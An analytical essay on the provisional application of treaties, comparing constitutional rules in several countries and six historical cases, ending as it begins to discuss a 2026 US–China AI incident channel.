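The EU could apply its Mercosur agreement before the European Parliament voted because the EU's founding treaties require only the Council's authorisation. A national government that wants to apply a treaty early needs both the authority to promise this to other states and enough power under existing domestic law to keep the promise.

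A government can easily have the authority to apply a treaty provisionally without the powers needed to carry it out. New Zealand's government joined the oil-sharing programme provisionally before it had a statute that let it direct oil companies. Conversely, a government may have the staff and telephones to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident, but if its constitution forbids provisional application, it cannot accept a duty to warn them until parliament approves the treaty.

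### When a domestic obstacle counts abroad

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify failing to perform a treaty. The word "party" excludes states for which the treaty is not yet in force, so the article does not obviously cover provisional application. The International Law Commission resolved this in guideline 10, which applies the same rule to any state that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally.

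The rule covers all domestic law, not only laws about treaties. If parliament refuses to fund an oil reserve, or a court forbids the government to hand over data, the state is still responsible to its treaty partners, because whether it has committed a wrongful act depends only on international law.

Article 46 covers the separate case in which the person who consented had no authority to do so. A state can invoke this lack of authority to invalidate its consent only if the violation of its law was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in accordance with normal practice. Guideline 11 applies the same test to provisional application.

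Few governments could pass the test of a manifest violation. Suppose a constitution requires parliament to approve "important" treaties, and the foreign minister agrees on her own to apply a fisheries treaty provisionally. Other governments cannot easily tell whether fisheries count as important, so the violation is probably not manifest. The Dutch government took an even stricter view when its parliament debated the Vienna Convention in the 1980s. It maintained that a failure to follow constitutional procedures could not invalidate a commitment at the international level, according to its own account in the United Nations' *The Netherlands (Kingdom of)* (2016).

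A government with a constitutional difficulty therefore needs to deal with it before signing. Guideline 12 lets states agree on limits based on their own law, as they did in the Energy Charter Treaty. Such limits may concern the content of the duties or the procedure for accepting them. The Commission also gives other examples that work quite differently in practice.

The free trade agreement between the EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and the Southern African Customs Union lets a state apply it provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit". Each government checks its own law first and, if it goes ahead, must notify the depositary, which lets the others see who is taking part.

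The Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of Russia and several other former Soviet states, used a riskier formula in its 2009 agreement on rapid-response forces. According to the International Law Commission's annex of sample clauses, the agreement applies provisionally from signature "unless it contravenes the national laws of the Parties". Members don't have to check for conflicts with their own laws or report them in advance, so the allies might learn of a legal obstacle only when they asked for troops.

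### How the United States makes binding agreements

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Presidents also conclude many binding executive agreements without that vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognises three sources of authority for these agreements and can combine them. The table adds political commitments, which need less authority.

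| Basis | What the legislature has approved | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier treaty | The Senate approved a treaty that authorises further agreements | Agreements with Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador and Liberia against illegal maritime operations, under a UN drugs convention and Article II |
| A statute | Congress passed an Act that authorises agreements, or that the State Department interprets that way | An agreement with the EU on satellite launches, which also relies on Article II |
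| The president's own powers under Article II | Nothing specific | A security agreement with Ukraine and the agreement establishing the Board of Peace |
| No binding agreement, only a political commitment | Nothing specific | The Islamabad memorandum with Iran, signed on 17 June 2026 |

In the reports it has published since the end of 2023, the State Department has cited statutes most often as authority for agreements with other countries, and earlier treaties least often. Some of these statutes expressly authorise such agreements, but others do not, and the department generally does not explain how it reads them.

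An earlier treaty can nevertheless be a strong basis for an executive agreement. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over American troops. The Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements, knowing that this one was planned. The Congressional Research Service thinks it unclear whether the Court would have decided the same way if the Senate had not known. Negotiators who expect to need quick follow-up agreements would do well to mention them in the treaty and describe them to the Senate.

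Agreements that rest on the president's powers alone are the fastest and the most contested. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but does not mention executive agreements or a general power to conduct foreign relations. The Supreme Court has upheld some agreements that settled claims against foreign governments, partly because the president has the power to recognise those governments. It has said little about how far the president's power to make agreements extends beyond such settlements.

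The Constitution does not mention provisional application either. When a president agrees to apply a treaty before the Senate has voted, that promise is in substance an executive agreement, so it needs one of the same three bases. The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary treaty in 1977 and have applied it provisionally ever since through repeated extensions, although the Senate has never approved it. An agreement with the Marshall Islands on stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction also provides for provisional application, in a clause that the International Law Commission cites.

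A senator could object that provisional application lets the president put a treaty into effect and ask for consent later. The usual answer is that he can promise provisionally only what he could have promised in a separate executive agreement. That answer is sound but incomplete, because the courts have left open much of what he can promise alone. It works well for a treaty that sets a boundary line between two navies, but much less well for one that regulates private citizens.

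### What Congress learns, and when

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were sometimes making international commitments without its knowledge. The original Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress each executive agreement within sixty days of its entry into force. Under that wording, an agreement could apply provisionally for years before the sixty days began.

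Congress amended the Act in 2022. *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* (2022), in the U.S. Code, now requires the Secretary to report, at least once a month, every international agreement that the government signed, concluded or otherwise finalised in the previous month, even if it is not yet in force. For each agreement, the Secretary must describe the legal authority in detail and cite specific provisions. If the government relies on Article II, the Secretary must explain why.

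The State Department has given thin explanations of its legal authority for these agreements. It often cites Article II with a few words in brackets, such as "conduct of foreign relations", and does not discuss how that power applies to the agreement. Where it cites Article II together with a statute, it does not make clear whether either would have been enough alone.

The amendment also covers political commitments for the first time. The executive had interpreted the older Act as excluding them, which *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* describes as a potentially large loophole. The government must now report a non-binding instrument if it could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the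 senior Democrat on the Senate committee used such a request to obtain diplomatic notes exchanged with El Salvador about detaining people removed from the United States. Instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt, which may exclude a considerable number.

Monthly reporting gives Congress a chance to act between an agreement's signature and its entry into force. Congress could pass a law against the agreement, attach conditions or refuse to fund it, and in the past it has prohibited presidents from joining certain kinds of agreement without its approval. But if an agreement applies from the day of signature, Congress receives the text after the commitment has begun, and would probably have to override the president's veto to stop it.

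### Money and companies

The U.S. Constitution forbids the government to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. A president can promise to pay a fifth of an inspection agency's budget but can send the money only if an existing appropriation covers it.

A US agreement with Canada on the Columbia River, which crosses their border, shows how an interim commitment can satisfy this rule. The two governments were still finalising changes to their treaty on the river and wanted compensation for flood protection to continue in the meantime. The State Department based an interim executive agreement on the existing treaty and on a statute in which Congress had already appropriated money for that compensation, so the president did not need a new vote.

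A US president has less freedom to command companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. Since Truman could not seize the mills even in wartime, a president is unlikely to gain the power to commandeer other businesses by signing an executive agreement on his own authority.

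Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may not bind US courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable domestic law, and that the president acting alone cannot make it so. Congress has to pass a statute unless the treaty was meant to operate directly as law.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing Act until October 1998. For those eighteen months the country had a full treaty duty to declare private chemical plants and open them to inspection, but lacked the legislation to make the owners comply. This gap between treaty duties and domestic powers, usually blamed on provisional application, can therefore also follow ratification. The Ford administration had avoided such a gap in 1975 by waiting for Congress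 to give it powers over oil companies before it consented definitively to the energy programme.

The president can act fastest where Congress has already given him the necessary power for some other reason. Before signing, his lawyers need to find an appropriation that covers the cost and a statute that applies to the companies concerned. An agreement that needs neither, such as one to share government data or keep an emergency telephone line open, can usually begin at once.

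### China's Standing Committee

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. This body of about 170 members exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates and concludes the agreements.

China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties lists the agreements that the Standing Committee must decide on, including peace treaties and other political treaties; treaties on borders, extradition and judicial assistance; and any agreement with provisions that differ from Chinese law. The State Council can approve many other agreements itself, and ministries can conclude some routine ones and need only file them.

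China's 1990 treaty law does not mention provisional application. China applied the Notification Convention provisionally in 1986, before the law existed. It is therefore unclear how far the State Council can apply a treaty that the Standing Committee has yet to ratify. The safest course would be for the State Council to accept early only the duties it could perform under existing Chinese law, because an agreement that conflicts with existing law must go to the Standing Committee.

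In practice China may need provisional application less than most countries. The Standing Committee normally meets every two months and can hold extra sessions. It can pass most kinds of legislation, so the same body can ratify a treaty and give officials the powers to carry it out. It is very unlikely to reject a treaty that the country's leaders want. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and then both houses of Congress to pass the legislation, and may lack the votes for either.

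### Switzerland: an urgent start and a deadline for the government

Switzerland regulates provisional application more closely than most countries. Article 7b of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997) allows the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, to apply a treaty provisionally without parliament's approval, but only when this is "necessary to safeguard important Swiss interests" and the matter is particularly urgent.

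In Switzerland, provisional application ends if the Federal Council does not submit the treaty to parliament for approval within six months. Parliament has no such deadline to decide, so if the Federal Council submits the treaty on time and parliament debates it for two years, Switzerland can continue to apply it provisionally throughout.

The Swiss Parliament wanted the rule because the government had applied an air transport agreement before members could vote on it. According to a parliamentary document on the proposal, early application left members with an unsatisfactory choice when the treaty reached them, since one of their options was to accept what the government had already done. Critics made the same complaint about CETA, but in Switzerland it led to a rule, which took effect in 2005.

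Switzerland strengthened its 2005 rules on provisional application in May 2015. Since then, the Federal Council has had to consult the responsible committees of both chambers before it applies a treaty provisionally, and it must refrain only if both committees object. It consults them by letter, according to the official gazette (Bundesblatt, 2024). The rule gives parliament a say at the start, when refusing is still easy, and a few dozen legislators can answer much sooner than two full chambers.

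The Federal Council can conclude minor treaties alone, so Article 7b does not apply to them. A treaty is not minor if, for example, it would have a one-time cost of more than five million francs or cost more than two million a year.

Swiss law also goes some way towards solving the problem of domestic powers. The official German text of the same Act, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Regierungs- und Verwaltungsorganisationsgesetz* (1997), regulates two kinds of emergency measure that the Federal Council can base directly on the constitution:

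- An ordinance lays down general rules. If the Federal Council issues one against an existing or imminent serious threat to public order or security, it lapses after six months unless the government has sent parliament a draft to replace it. An ordinance to protect the country's interests can last up to four years, with one extension.
- An order deals with a particular case. The Federal Council must inform the responsible parliamentary body within 24 hours of deciding on it.

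The Swiss government can sometimes, within the same week, accept an international obligation and give itself the legal power to carry it out. Parliament considers both decisions afterwards.

### The Netherlands: no early application against a statute

The Dutch constitution prevents treaties from binding the Kingdom without parliament's prior approval, but a 1994 statute makes an exception for provisional application. The Dutch government told the United Nations that the exception applies only "if the interests of the Kingdom so require". The government must weigh those interests against parliament's right to approve the treaty first and explain its reasons in the bill that seeks approval. The Council of State, which reviews the bill, insists on specific reasons.

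The statute bars the government from provisionally applying a treaty that conflicts with the constitution. If the treaty requires parliament's approval, the government also may not provisionally apply any provision that conflicts with an Act of Parliament.

This second bar matters a great deal in the Netherlands because Article 94 of the constitution, which *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012) reproduces in English, requires courts to set aside a statute that conflicts with treaty provisions that are "binding on all persons". Without the bar, ministers could override an Act of Parliament by signing a treaty and applying it provisionally.

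Provisions that bind private people take effect only after the government has published both the treaty and the fact that it will apply provisionally. Until recently they normally took effect at the start of the second month after publication, although the foreign minister could shorten the wait to one day. An amending law, the Staatsblad's *Rijkswet van 22 april 2026* (2026), replaces the second-month rule with a single day, which apparently makes the one-day wait the general rule.

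The Dutch government must also notify parliament without delay. The Council of State has criticised it for taking almost two months. The written deadline is looser than the Swiss one because the statute gives no number of days, but waiting six months would clearly break it.

A country's laws may also change after provisional application begins. New social security legislation in 2011 led the Dutch government to stop provisionally applying agreements with Brazil and Mali, among others. It could do this simply by giving notice.

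### Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia

Germany's Basic Law has no article on provisional application. Article 59(2) requires the legislature to approve by federal law any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. German governments have therefore generally promised early application only as far as existing law allows. In letters exchanged with the Netherlands in 2004 about taxing savings income in Aruba, Germany proposed provisional application "within the framework of our respective domestic constitutional requirements". It had limited its early application of the Chernobyl conventions in much the same way. When the EU provisionally applies an agreement, the Constitutional Court can also set conditions for Germany's vote, as it did with CETA.

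In the United Kingdom, ministers conclude treaties under powers inherited from the Crown. Under Part 2 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a treaty "is not to be ratified unless" ministers have laid it before Parliament for 21 sitting days and neither house has voted against it. The Act does not restrict provisional application, so ministers can agree to apply a treaty provisionally without a vote in Parliament. However, they cannot use a treaty to change domestic law, which only Parliament can do.

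British ministers therefore have wide power to make international commitments but can do little to carry them out without legislation. A government with a secure majority can get that legislation passed very quickly. Parliament took the bill for the trade agreement with the EU through all its stages on 30 December 2020, two days before provisional application began. This speed reduced scrutiny, because members had a single day to consider an agreement of more than a thousand pages.

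Russia's 1995 law on treaties expressly permits provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the signatories have agreed to it. Under Article 23, if the treaty needs ratification, the government must submit it to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, within six months. This deadline resembles the Swiss one and has the same gap, which allowed Russia to keep applying the Energy Charter Treaty for years without a vote in favour. In 2012, Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not provisionally apply an unpublished treaty that affected people's rights, a safeguard similar in purpose to the Dutch rule on publication.

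### Costa Rica: no provisional application at all

Costa Rica ruled out two of the main shortcuts in reservations to the Vienna Convention. In one, it explained that its constitution does not permit the provisional application of treaties. It made the other, to the articles on consent by signature, because its legislature must approve every consent to be bound by a treaty.

If a Costa Rican foreign minister nevertheless signed a treaty that applied provisionally from signature, Costa Rica would have an unusually good argument under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that the minister's consent was invalid. The rule the minister broke is fundamental because it comes from the constitution and concerns the division of power between government and legislature. Any other government could have found the rule in the public list of reservations to the Convention, so the violation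 would be hard to miss.

If a state's constitution does not allow provisional application, negotiators who want the state to take part from the beginning can make provisional application optional, so that the state can sign without it. They can also ask the government for a political commitment to act as the treaty requires until its legislature votes, as long as existing law allows it to.

### Foreign inspectors on a Monday

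The differences are clearer for a duty that few governments could perform without their legislatures. Suppose that Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States sign a treaty on Monday 3 March 2031. It requires them to let foreign inspectors into private laboratories that make synthetic DNA, even if the owner objects. The treaty is subject to ratification but applies provisionally from signature, and it has no limitation clause. No existing law in the three countries gives foreign inspectors a right of entry.

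In Switzerland, the Federal Council must consult the two parliamentary committees before Monday. If only one objects, the Council can still go ahead, provided it considers the treaty urgent and important enough. It also needs a power of entry, so it issues orders to the laboratories on Monday and informs parliament by Tuesday.

A laboratory owner could challenge the order in court. The Swiss constitution normally requires a statute for serious restrictions on basic rights, with an exception for serious and immediate danger. The government would have a strong case if someone had just released an engineered virus, but a weak one if the treaty was only a precaution. Whatever happened in court, provisional application would end unless the government submitted the treaty to parliament by 3 September.

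**The Netherlands.** Dutch lawyers have to decide before Monday whether the inspection duty conflicts with any statute. If it does, the government may not apply that duty provisionally, but it can apply the rest of the treaty if the text allows this. The constitution requires a statute for entering a home against the occupant's will, so inspectors could not enter a laboratory in somebody's house if the occupant refused.

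If there is no conflict, the government could publish the treaty and argue that the right of entry binds private owners from the next day. This argument works only if the clause is precise enough for a court to apply directly. A more cautious government would rely on its own officials' existing powers. Under Dutch administrative law, officials who supervise compliance with a statute can enter business premises and bring people they choose. If they already supervise these laboratories under a biosafety law, they could bring foreign inspectors, but only for checks that serve that law.

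**The United States.** The president could sign on his own authority, and the State Department would report the agreement to Congress in April. Inspectors could visit government laboratories and any company that agreed to admit them that week. If a company refused, the president would have no statute to compel it. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that even federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without consent. Congress would have to create a warrant procedure, as it did for chemical inspections in 1998.

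If the American company refused entry on Tuesday, the United States would be in breach of the treaty. Guideline 10 would prevent it from using the Fourth Amendment as an excuse. An argument that the president had no authority to sign would probably fail too, because American lawyers disagree about the extent of his powers, so the violation could hardly be obvious to a foreign government. The Netherlands would face a similar difficulty if its lawyers had overlooked a conflicting statute.

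A limitation clause would help the three states to different degrees. Under the test the Dutch Supreme Court applied to Russia, a state can rely on the clause only if there is an actual conflict with its law, not just a missing rule. The United States could point to a constitutional prohibition on warrantless entry. A state that merely had no statute on foreign inspectors would have a weaker case.

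Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one state demands a surprise inspection of a site in another, the inspected state must allow the greatest possible access, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. A state with a strict constitution can therefore keep inspectors out of a particular room, but it still has to offer them something else, such as records or samples.

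## What the shortcuts gained and what they cost in consent

Governments accept the constitutional risks of applying a treaty early because they expect to gain time. The time gained varied widely across the six cases. The table shows the number of days from signature, or from accession for Syria. First application is the first day on which at least some states owed one another duties under the treaty, even if none had to act yet.

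| Case | Shortcut | Days to first application | Days to entry into force | Limits in the text | Did a costly duty fall due early? | How provisional application ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Program, 1974 | Provisional application by every signatory, and a binding decision through the OECD | 0 | 427 | Each state's legislation | Almost certainly not; no member had to share oil | Entry into force, in 1976 for most founders and 1981 for Turkey |
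| Notification Convention, 1986 | Three definitive signatures, and voluntary provisional application | 0 | 31 | None, but several states added their own | Not at Goiânia, which fell outside the duty to warn | Entry into force, state by state; North Korea never ratified |
| GATT, 1947 | Provisional application through a side agreement | 63 | Never | Existing legislation, for Part II only | Yes: tariff cuts and import rules | The WTO replaced it in 1995 |
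| Energy Charter Treaty, 1994 | Provisional application from signature, with an opt-out | 0 | About 1,200 | Each state's constitution, laws and regulations | Yes: about $50 billion in damages against Russia | Entry into force for states that ratified; Russia left by notice in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention in Syria, 2013 | Declaration of provisional application, and a Security Council resolution | 0 | 30 | None | Yes: inspections and the first destruction of equipment | Entry into force |
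| EU–Canada agreement, 2016 | Provisional application of part of the text | 326 | Not in force | A list of exclusions, including investor tribunals | Tariff cuts, but no investor claims | It continues |

### How much time each shortcut saved

The energy programme applied provisionally for fourteen months before it entered into force, and the Notification Convention for only one. The Convention's period was short because a second shortcut, definitive signature, had already removed most of the wait, so the difference does not show that provisional application worked better for the energy programme. Without the three definitive signatures, the Convention would have entered into force 122 days later, and provisional application would have gained 153 days instead of 31.

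The two treaties also set very different thresholds for entry into force. Three signatures on the first day were enough for the Notification Convention, while the energy programme in practice had to wait for the United States, which was waiting for Congress. But when the programme entered into force, it covered states with 121 of the 148 votes, whereas the Notification Convention at first covered three states, only one of which had nuclear power stations.

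Counting by state reverses the comparison. The median founder of the energy programme applied it provisionally for fourteen months, compared with about twenty-seven months for the median of the twelve states known to have declared provisional application after Chernobyl. One likely reason is that late signatories of the energy programme had to ask for an extension every few months, while the Chernobyl signatories had no such requirement.

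These figures probably overstate the time saved, because a government has less reason to ratify a treaty quickly once it is working. If the energy programme had not applied from the start, Congress might have acted before December 1975.

For Syria, provisional application gained at most thirty days. Inspectors worked during thirteen of them, and the destruction of equipment began eight days before the Convention entered into force. The time gained for GATT and the EU–Canada agreement can't be measured this way because neither has entered into force. Without provisional application, Canadian and European exporters would still be waiting for tariff cuts that began in 2017.

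How governments used the time matters more than how long it lasted. The energy programme's members were insured for fourteen months against a shortage that did not come, while Syria's thirty days allowed inspectors to enter a country at war.

### What the fast cases had in common

Counting days from signature leaves out the time spent negotiating. From the start of the crisis to the first binding duty, the energy programme took about thirteen months and the Notification Convention took 153 days. The Syrian case took 24 days, or 37 if only the Security Council's resolution counts.

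Cases with more text prepared in advance were faster. Syria joined a treaty that had been in force since 1997. The experts in Vienna started from guidelines that the IAEA had written after Three Mile Island. The negotiators of the energy programme had a 1972 scheme that had just failed, and they replaced most of it. But they were also bargaining over a more demanding duty, since sharing oil in a shortage is harder than making a telephone call, so these three cases cannot show whether prepared text or a lighter duty explains the speed. All six cases drew on earlier text (GATT took its general rules from the draft trade charter), so they cannot show what happens without it. The EU–Canada agreement does show that a finished text is not enough to ensure speed, because it took 326 days to start after signature.

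The energy programme, the Chernobyl conventions and the Syrian inspections all relied on an existing organisation. GATT had none but still started in 63 days. Each country's customs officers could apply the new tariffs themselves, and the members borrowed a secretariat later. An organisation seems to be essential only for some duties, such as inspection.

The best evidence concerns duties that a government can perform without new legislation. The two Chernobyl conventions opened for signature on the same day and had the same threshold for entry into force. The one that required warnings entered into force after 31 days, while the one that required legal immunities took 153 days.

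The energy programme and the Energy Charter Treaty are not real counterexamples, although both applied from signature when many governments lacked the laws to carry them out in full. The programme's members were never asked to perform their hardest duty, and investors from other treaty countries sued Russia over its duties under the treaty. A duty beyond the executive's powers can formally begin at signature, but the state may later be unable to perform it or may have to pay for the breach.

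Canada avoids this problem by legislating first. In the United Nations' *Information concerning the practice of States in relation to the provisional application*, Canada explains that if a treaty needs implementing legislation, it delays provisional application until that legislation is in force. It therefore passed an implementing Act before applying its agreement with the EU. The EU waited for the European Parliament's consent. Those two steps account for much of the 326 days between signature and provisional application. The EU did not wait for the European Parliament before applying its interim trade agreement with Mercosur, which started 104 days after signature.

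### Why six cases cannot give a success rate

The six cases are a tiny and unusual sample. In *The Provisional Application of Treaties*, Gómez-Robledo (2018), who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, counts 1,733 treaties in the UN's register that are subject to provisional application. Few of these treaties attract any attention. Belarus told the United Nations that it alone had used the technique more than 200 times.

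All six cases got far enough to start, though not all were successes. GATT is well known partly because it stayed provisional for so long, and the Energy Charter Treaty because of the size of the Yukos awards. Attempts are much harder to find when a government refused a proposal for provisional application, or when negotiators included a clause that nobody used.

Official records make the problem worse. Germany publishes the start of provisional application and the treaty's entry into force in its official bulletins, but not the end of provisional application, according to GPIL's *Germany's position and practice on provisional application of treaties* (2021). A researcher relying on those bulletins could not tell which agreements Germany had stopped applying. The UN's 1946 registration rules in effect treat provisional application as entry into force, as Gómez-Robledo points out.

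So the cases can show how a shortcut works and what can go wrong, but not how often it succeeds. Some failed attempts may also have had a prepared text, an existing organisation and modest duties.

### Legislatures and the accomplished fact

The most serious objection to early application is that legislators vote on an agreement after it has already taken effect. When the European Commission announced in February 2026 that it would apply the Mercosur agreement, Benoît Cassart, a liberal member of the European Parliament, called it "a question of democratic respect", and Saskia Bricmont, a Green, called it a "denial of democracy". The Brussels Times' *Belgian francophone MEPs accuse Commission of 'forcing through' Mercosur deal* also reports that Flemish members from two other parties supported the decision. Members' views of the procedure seem to have matched their views of the agreement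 fairly closely, though that does not make the objection wrong.

The worry also predates this dispute. Gómez-Robledo recounts that when the International Law Commission began its study, some members and some governments objected even to listing the advantages of provisional application. They feared the Commission would appear to promote a way around constitutional requirements.

Defenders reply that a state can usually leave a provisionally applied treaty much more easily than a ratified one. *Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy*, an article on how treaties bind later legislatures, starts from an account of democracy that emphasises the power of new majorities to revise their predecessors' decisions. By that standard, a provisionally applied treaty is usually better than a ratified one, because a new majority can leave it sooner. The Energy Charter Treaty is an exception, because some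 of its obligations continue for twenty years after a state leaves.

But critics object to the lack of a vote at the beginning, and the power to revise a decision later does not replace that vote. Leaving can also be much harder in practice than in law. The Netherlands did end provisional application of its social security agreements with Botswana, Brazil and Mali, but these were narrow bilateral treaties. No legislature in the six cases is known to have ended provisional application by voting a treaty down.

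A better reply is that legislatures can often vote first. They can authorise a whole class of agreements in advance, as Canada has done in its transport legislation, or vote on the particular treaty before it applies. Austria applies treaties provisionally only after its parliament has approved them. If a treaty leaves no time for this, Austria declares that it will start applying it later than the other states (the United Nations reproduces its statement).

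The Mercosur agreement shows that a vote need not take long, since Argentina and Uruguay completed their ratifications forty days after signature. Brazil had to ratify before applying the agreement because its constitutional system does not allow provisional application, and it made a reservation to Article 25 of the Vienna Convention for that reason. It does not object to its partners applying treaties provisionally. In South America, the agreement therefore applies only to countries that have ratified it, while in Europe it took effect without the European Parliament's consent.

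The European Parliament was partly responsible for this. It postponed its own vote by asking the Court of Justice for an opinion, and MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) reports that the opinion could take until early 2028. The European Commission was therefore choosing between early application and a wait of perhaps two years. Before the Commission's announcement, Verfassungsblog (2026) had warned that the Parliament might have "shot itself in the foot", because by challenging the separate trade agreement it risked losing its formal say over when the trade parts of broader agreements start to apply.

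### Who pays for delay

The best general argument for early application is that waiting for every legislature leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Its force depends on whom the delay harms and whether anyone can repair that harm later. The argument was very strong in Syria, where soldiers could have used the chemical weapons during the thirty-day wait. It was reasonable after Chernobyl, because another reactor could have failed at any time and no one could have repaired the harm from a late warning.

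The case for speed is weaker for trade. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, justified the Mercosur decision by saying that the EU should secure "first-mover advantage". Reuters' *EU fast-tracks contentious trade deal with South America's Mercosur* put the potential saving on EU exports at around €4 billion in duties. But the tariffs fall gradually, over as long as sixteen years, so exporters would not lose the full saving by waiting two years. Speed also hurts some producers. MercoPress reports that an economist at BBVA Research expects Europe's extensive beef farmers and its sugar and bioethanol producers to lose from the agreement. The agreement limits beef and poultry imports by quota, and the EU has a reserve to compensate farmers, but a court ruling in 2028 would do little for a farmer who had gone out of business in 2027.

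Early application is easiest to defend, then, when waiting would do irreparable harm and starting would not.

### Bad drafting, permanence and latecomers

Critics also argue that haste leads negotiators to draft hard provisions badly, but the evidence for this is thin. The Notification Convention did leave its key phrase "radiological safety significance" undefined, and the energy programme's limitation clause was clumsy. But the most expensive ambiguity in the six cases is in the Energy Charter Treaty, which was not an emergency agreement. Nor was the agreement between the EU and Canada, which left it unclear whether Germany could end provisional application by itself. Hurried negotiators are more likely to leave difficult subjects out altogether, although after Chernobyl the nuclear-weapon states would probably have kept weapons accidents out of a slower treaty too.

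The International Law Commission notes that governments also remain free to amend a treaty while they apply it provisionally. But they must agree on the amendment, and states that benefit from a flaw may refuse. For decades, GATT's members could not remove the exemption for old laws, and panels could only narrow it.

That exemption is also the clearest example of a temporary rule becoming permanent. Commodity agreements provide another. Governments extended the International Tropical Timber Agreement of 1994 several times without its ever definitively entering into force, and Guatemala, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland acceded during the extensions, according to the International Law Commission. Members who keep renewing an agreement often do want it, but a government can also renew an agreement, or simply let it run, without explaining to its legislature why it has never asked for a vote. CEPS's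 *The provisional application of the EU-Mercosur agreement matters… despite the legal uncertainty* (2026) stresses the importance of starting early and calls provisional application "decisive – even if legally incomplete", a description that opponents could also use.

The complaint that later members inherit terms they did not write is weaker. Any state that accedes to a treaty accepts a text others negotiated, and it can decline to join. Newcomers to GATT even had one advantage, because they could keep protectionist laws passed long after the founders' cut-off date. Their real difficulty was that staying out put them at a greater disadvantage as more of their trading partners joined. Provisional application contributed to this only by letting the founders start sooner.

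### Which safeguards held

Partial application has the best record, provided that governments name what they leave out. The Council of the EU excluded investor tribunals from the provisional application of the Canada agreement in 2016, and the tribunals still cannot hear a claim under it. General exclusions did much worse. Panels were still hearing disputes over GATT's exemption for existing legislation in the 1990s, and the Yukos dispute over a similar clause in the Energy Charter Treaty lasted until 2021, twelve years after the arbitrators first ruled on it. A precise exclusion lets a legislature see which decisions remain open, but it gives the legislature no say over the parts already being applied.

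Expiry dates produced mixed results. The EU and the United Kingdom began applying their trade agreement on 1 January 2021, before the European Parliament had consented. They extended provisional application once, at the end of February, and it ended on schedule on 30 April, after the Parliament had voted. The date forced a decision but also made it very hard for members to vote against the agreement, since they knew that the arrangement would lapse within days if they rejected it. The United States and Cuba, by contrast, have renewed the provisional application of their maritime boundary treaty since the 1970s. An expiry date works if at least one side needs a permanent treaty, but two sides content with a temporary one can keep extending it.

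States rarely met ratification deadlines. Fourteen of the energy programme's sixteen founders missed theirs. The repeated reviews helped, and every founder eventually consented, though Japan probably used the OECD route. Russia's government sent the Energy Charter Treaty to parliament, which never approved it. The Swiss rule is stricter because provisional application ends automatically if the government misses its six-month deadline for submitting the treaty to parliament. The Federal Council must then notify the other parties (text on droit-bilingue.ch). Until it does, they can probably still hold Switzerland to the treaty, because a deadline in Swiss law does not by itself end an international obligation.

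**Exit by notice** worked whenever a government wanted to use it. Russia left the Energy Charter Treaty this way, and four governments left GATT. But leaving does not always end a state's duties, and some of Russia's last for twenty years after its exit. The Dutch government has acknowledged a similar limit, telling the United Nations that a state may be unable to withdraw a declaration of provisional application unconditionally where this would harm third parties who had acted in good faith. Exit by notice also leaves the decision with the government, which is usually the body that wanted to start early. A legislature that wants to leave has to make the government send the notice.

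**Notice to parliament** is the weakest of the five because it informs parliament without giving it any power to decide. The Dutch Council of State has criticised late notice, but even prompt notice may arrive after the treaty has started to apply. Swiss parliamentary committees have more power because the committees of the two chambers can jointly block early application.

The European Parliament had more than notice, because by custom the EU waited for its consent before applying an agreement. According to Verfassungsblog, the EU had followed this custom since 2009, except for its agreement with the United Kingdom. It waited on the agreement with Canada, when a majority in the Parliament was willing to consent, but not on the one with Mercosur, when a majority wanted to hear from the court first. The European Parliament (2026) notes that it has regretted past Council decisions to allow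 early application, but it can do little more while the custom is not law.

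## Which parts of an emergency AI agreement could start on signature

In the six cases, governments could start carrying out a treaty duty early with little trouble if they already had the legal power to do so. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Using the channel requires few new powers, but even the agreement to set it up was probably not legally binding.

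### What governments had agreed by December 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September. Their governments then announced the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November. They issued separate texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and claimed that both leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council continued to use "AI".

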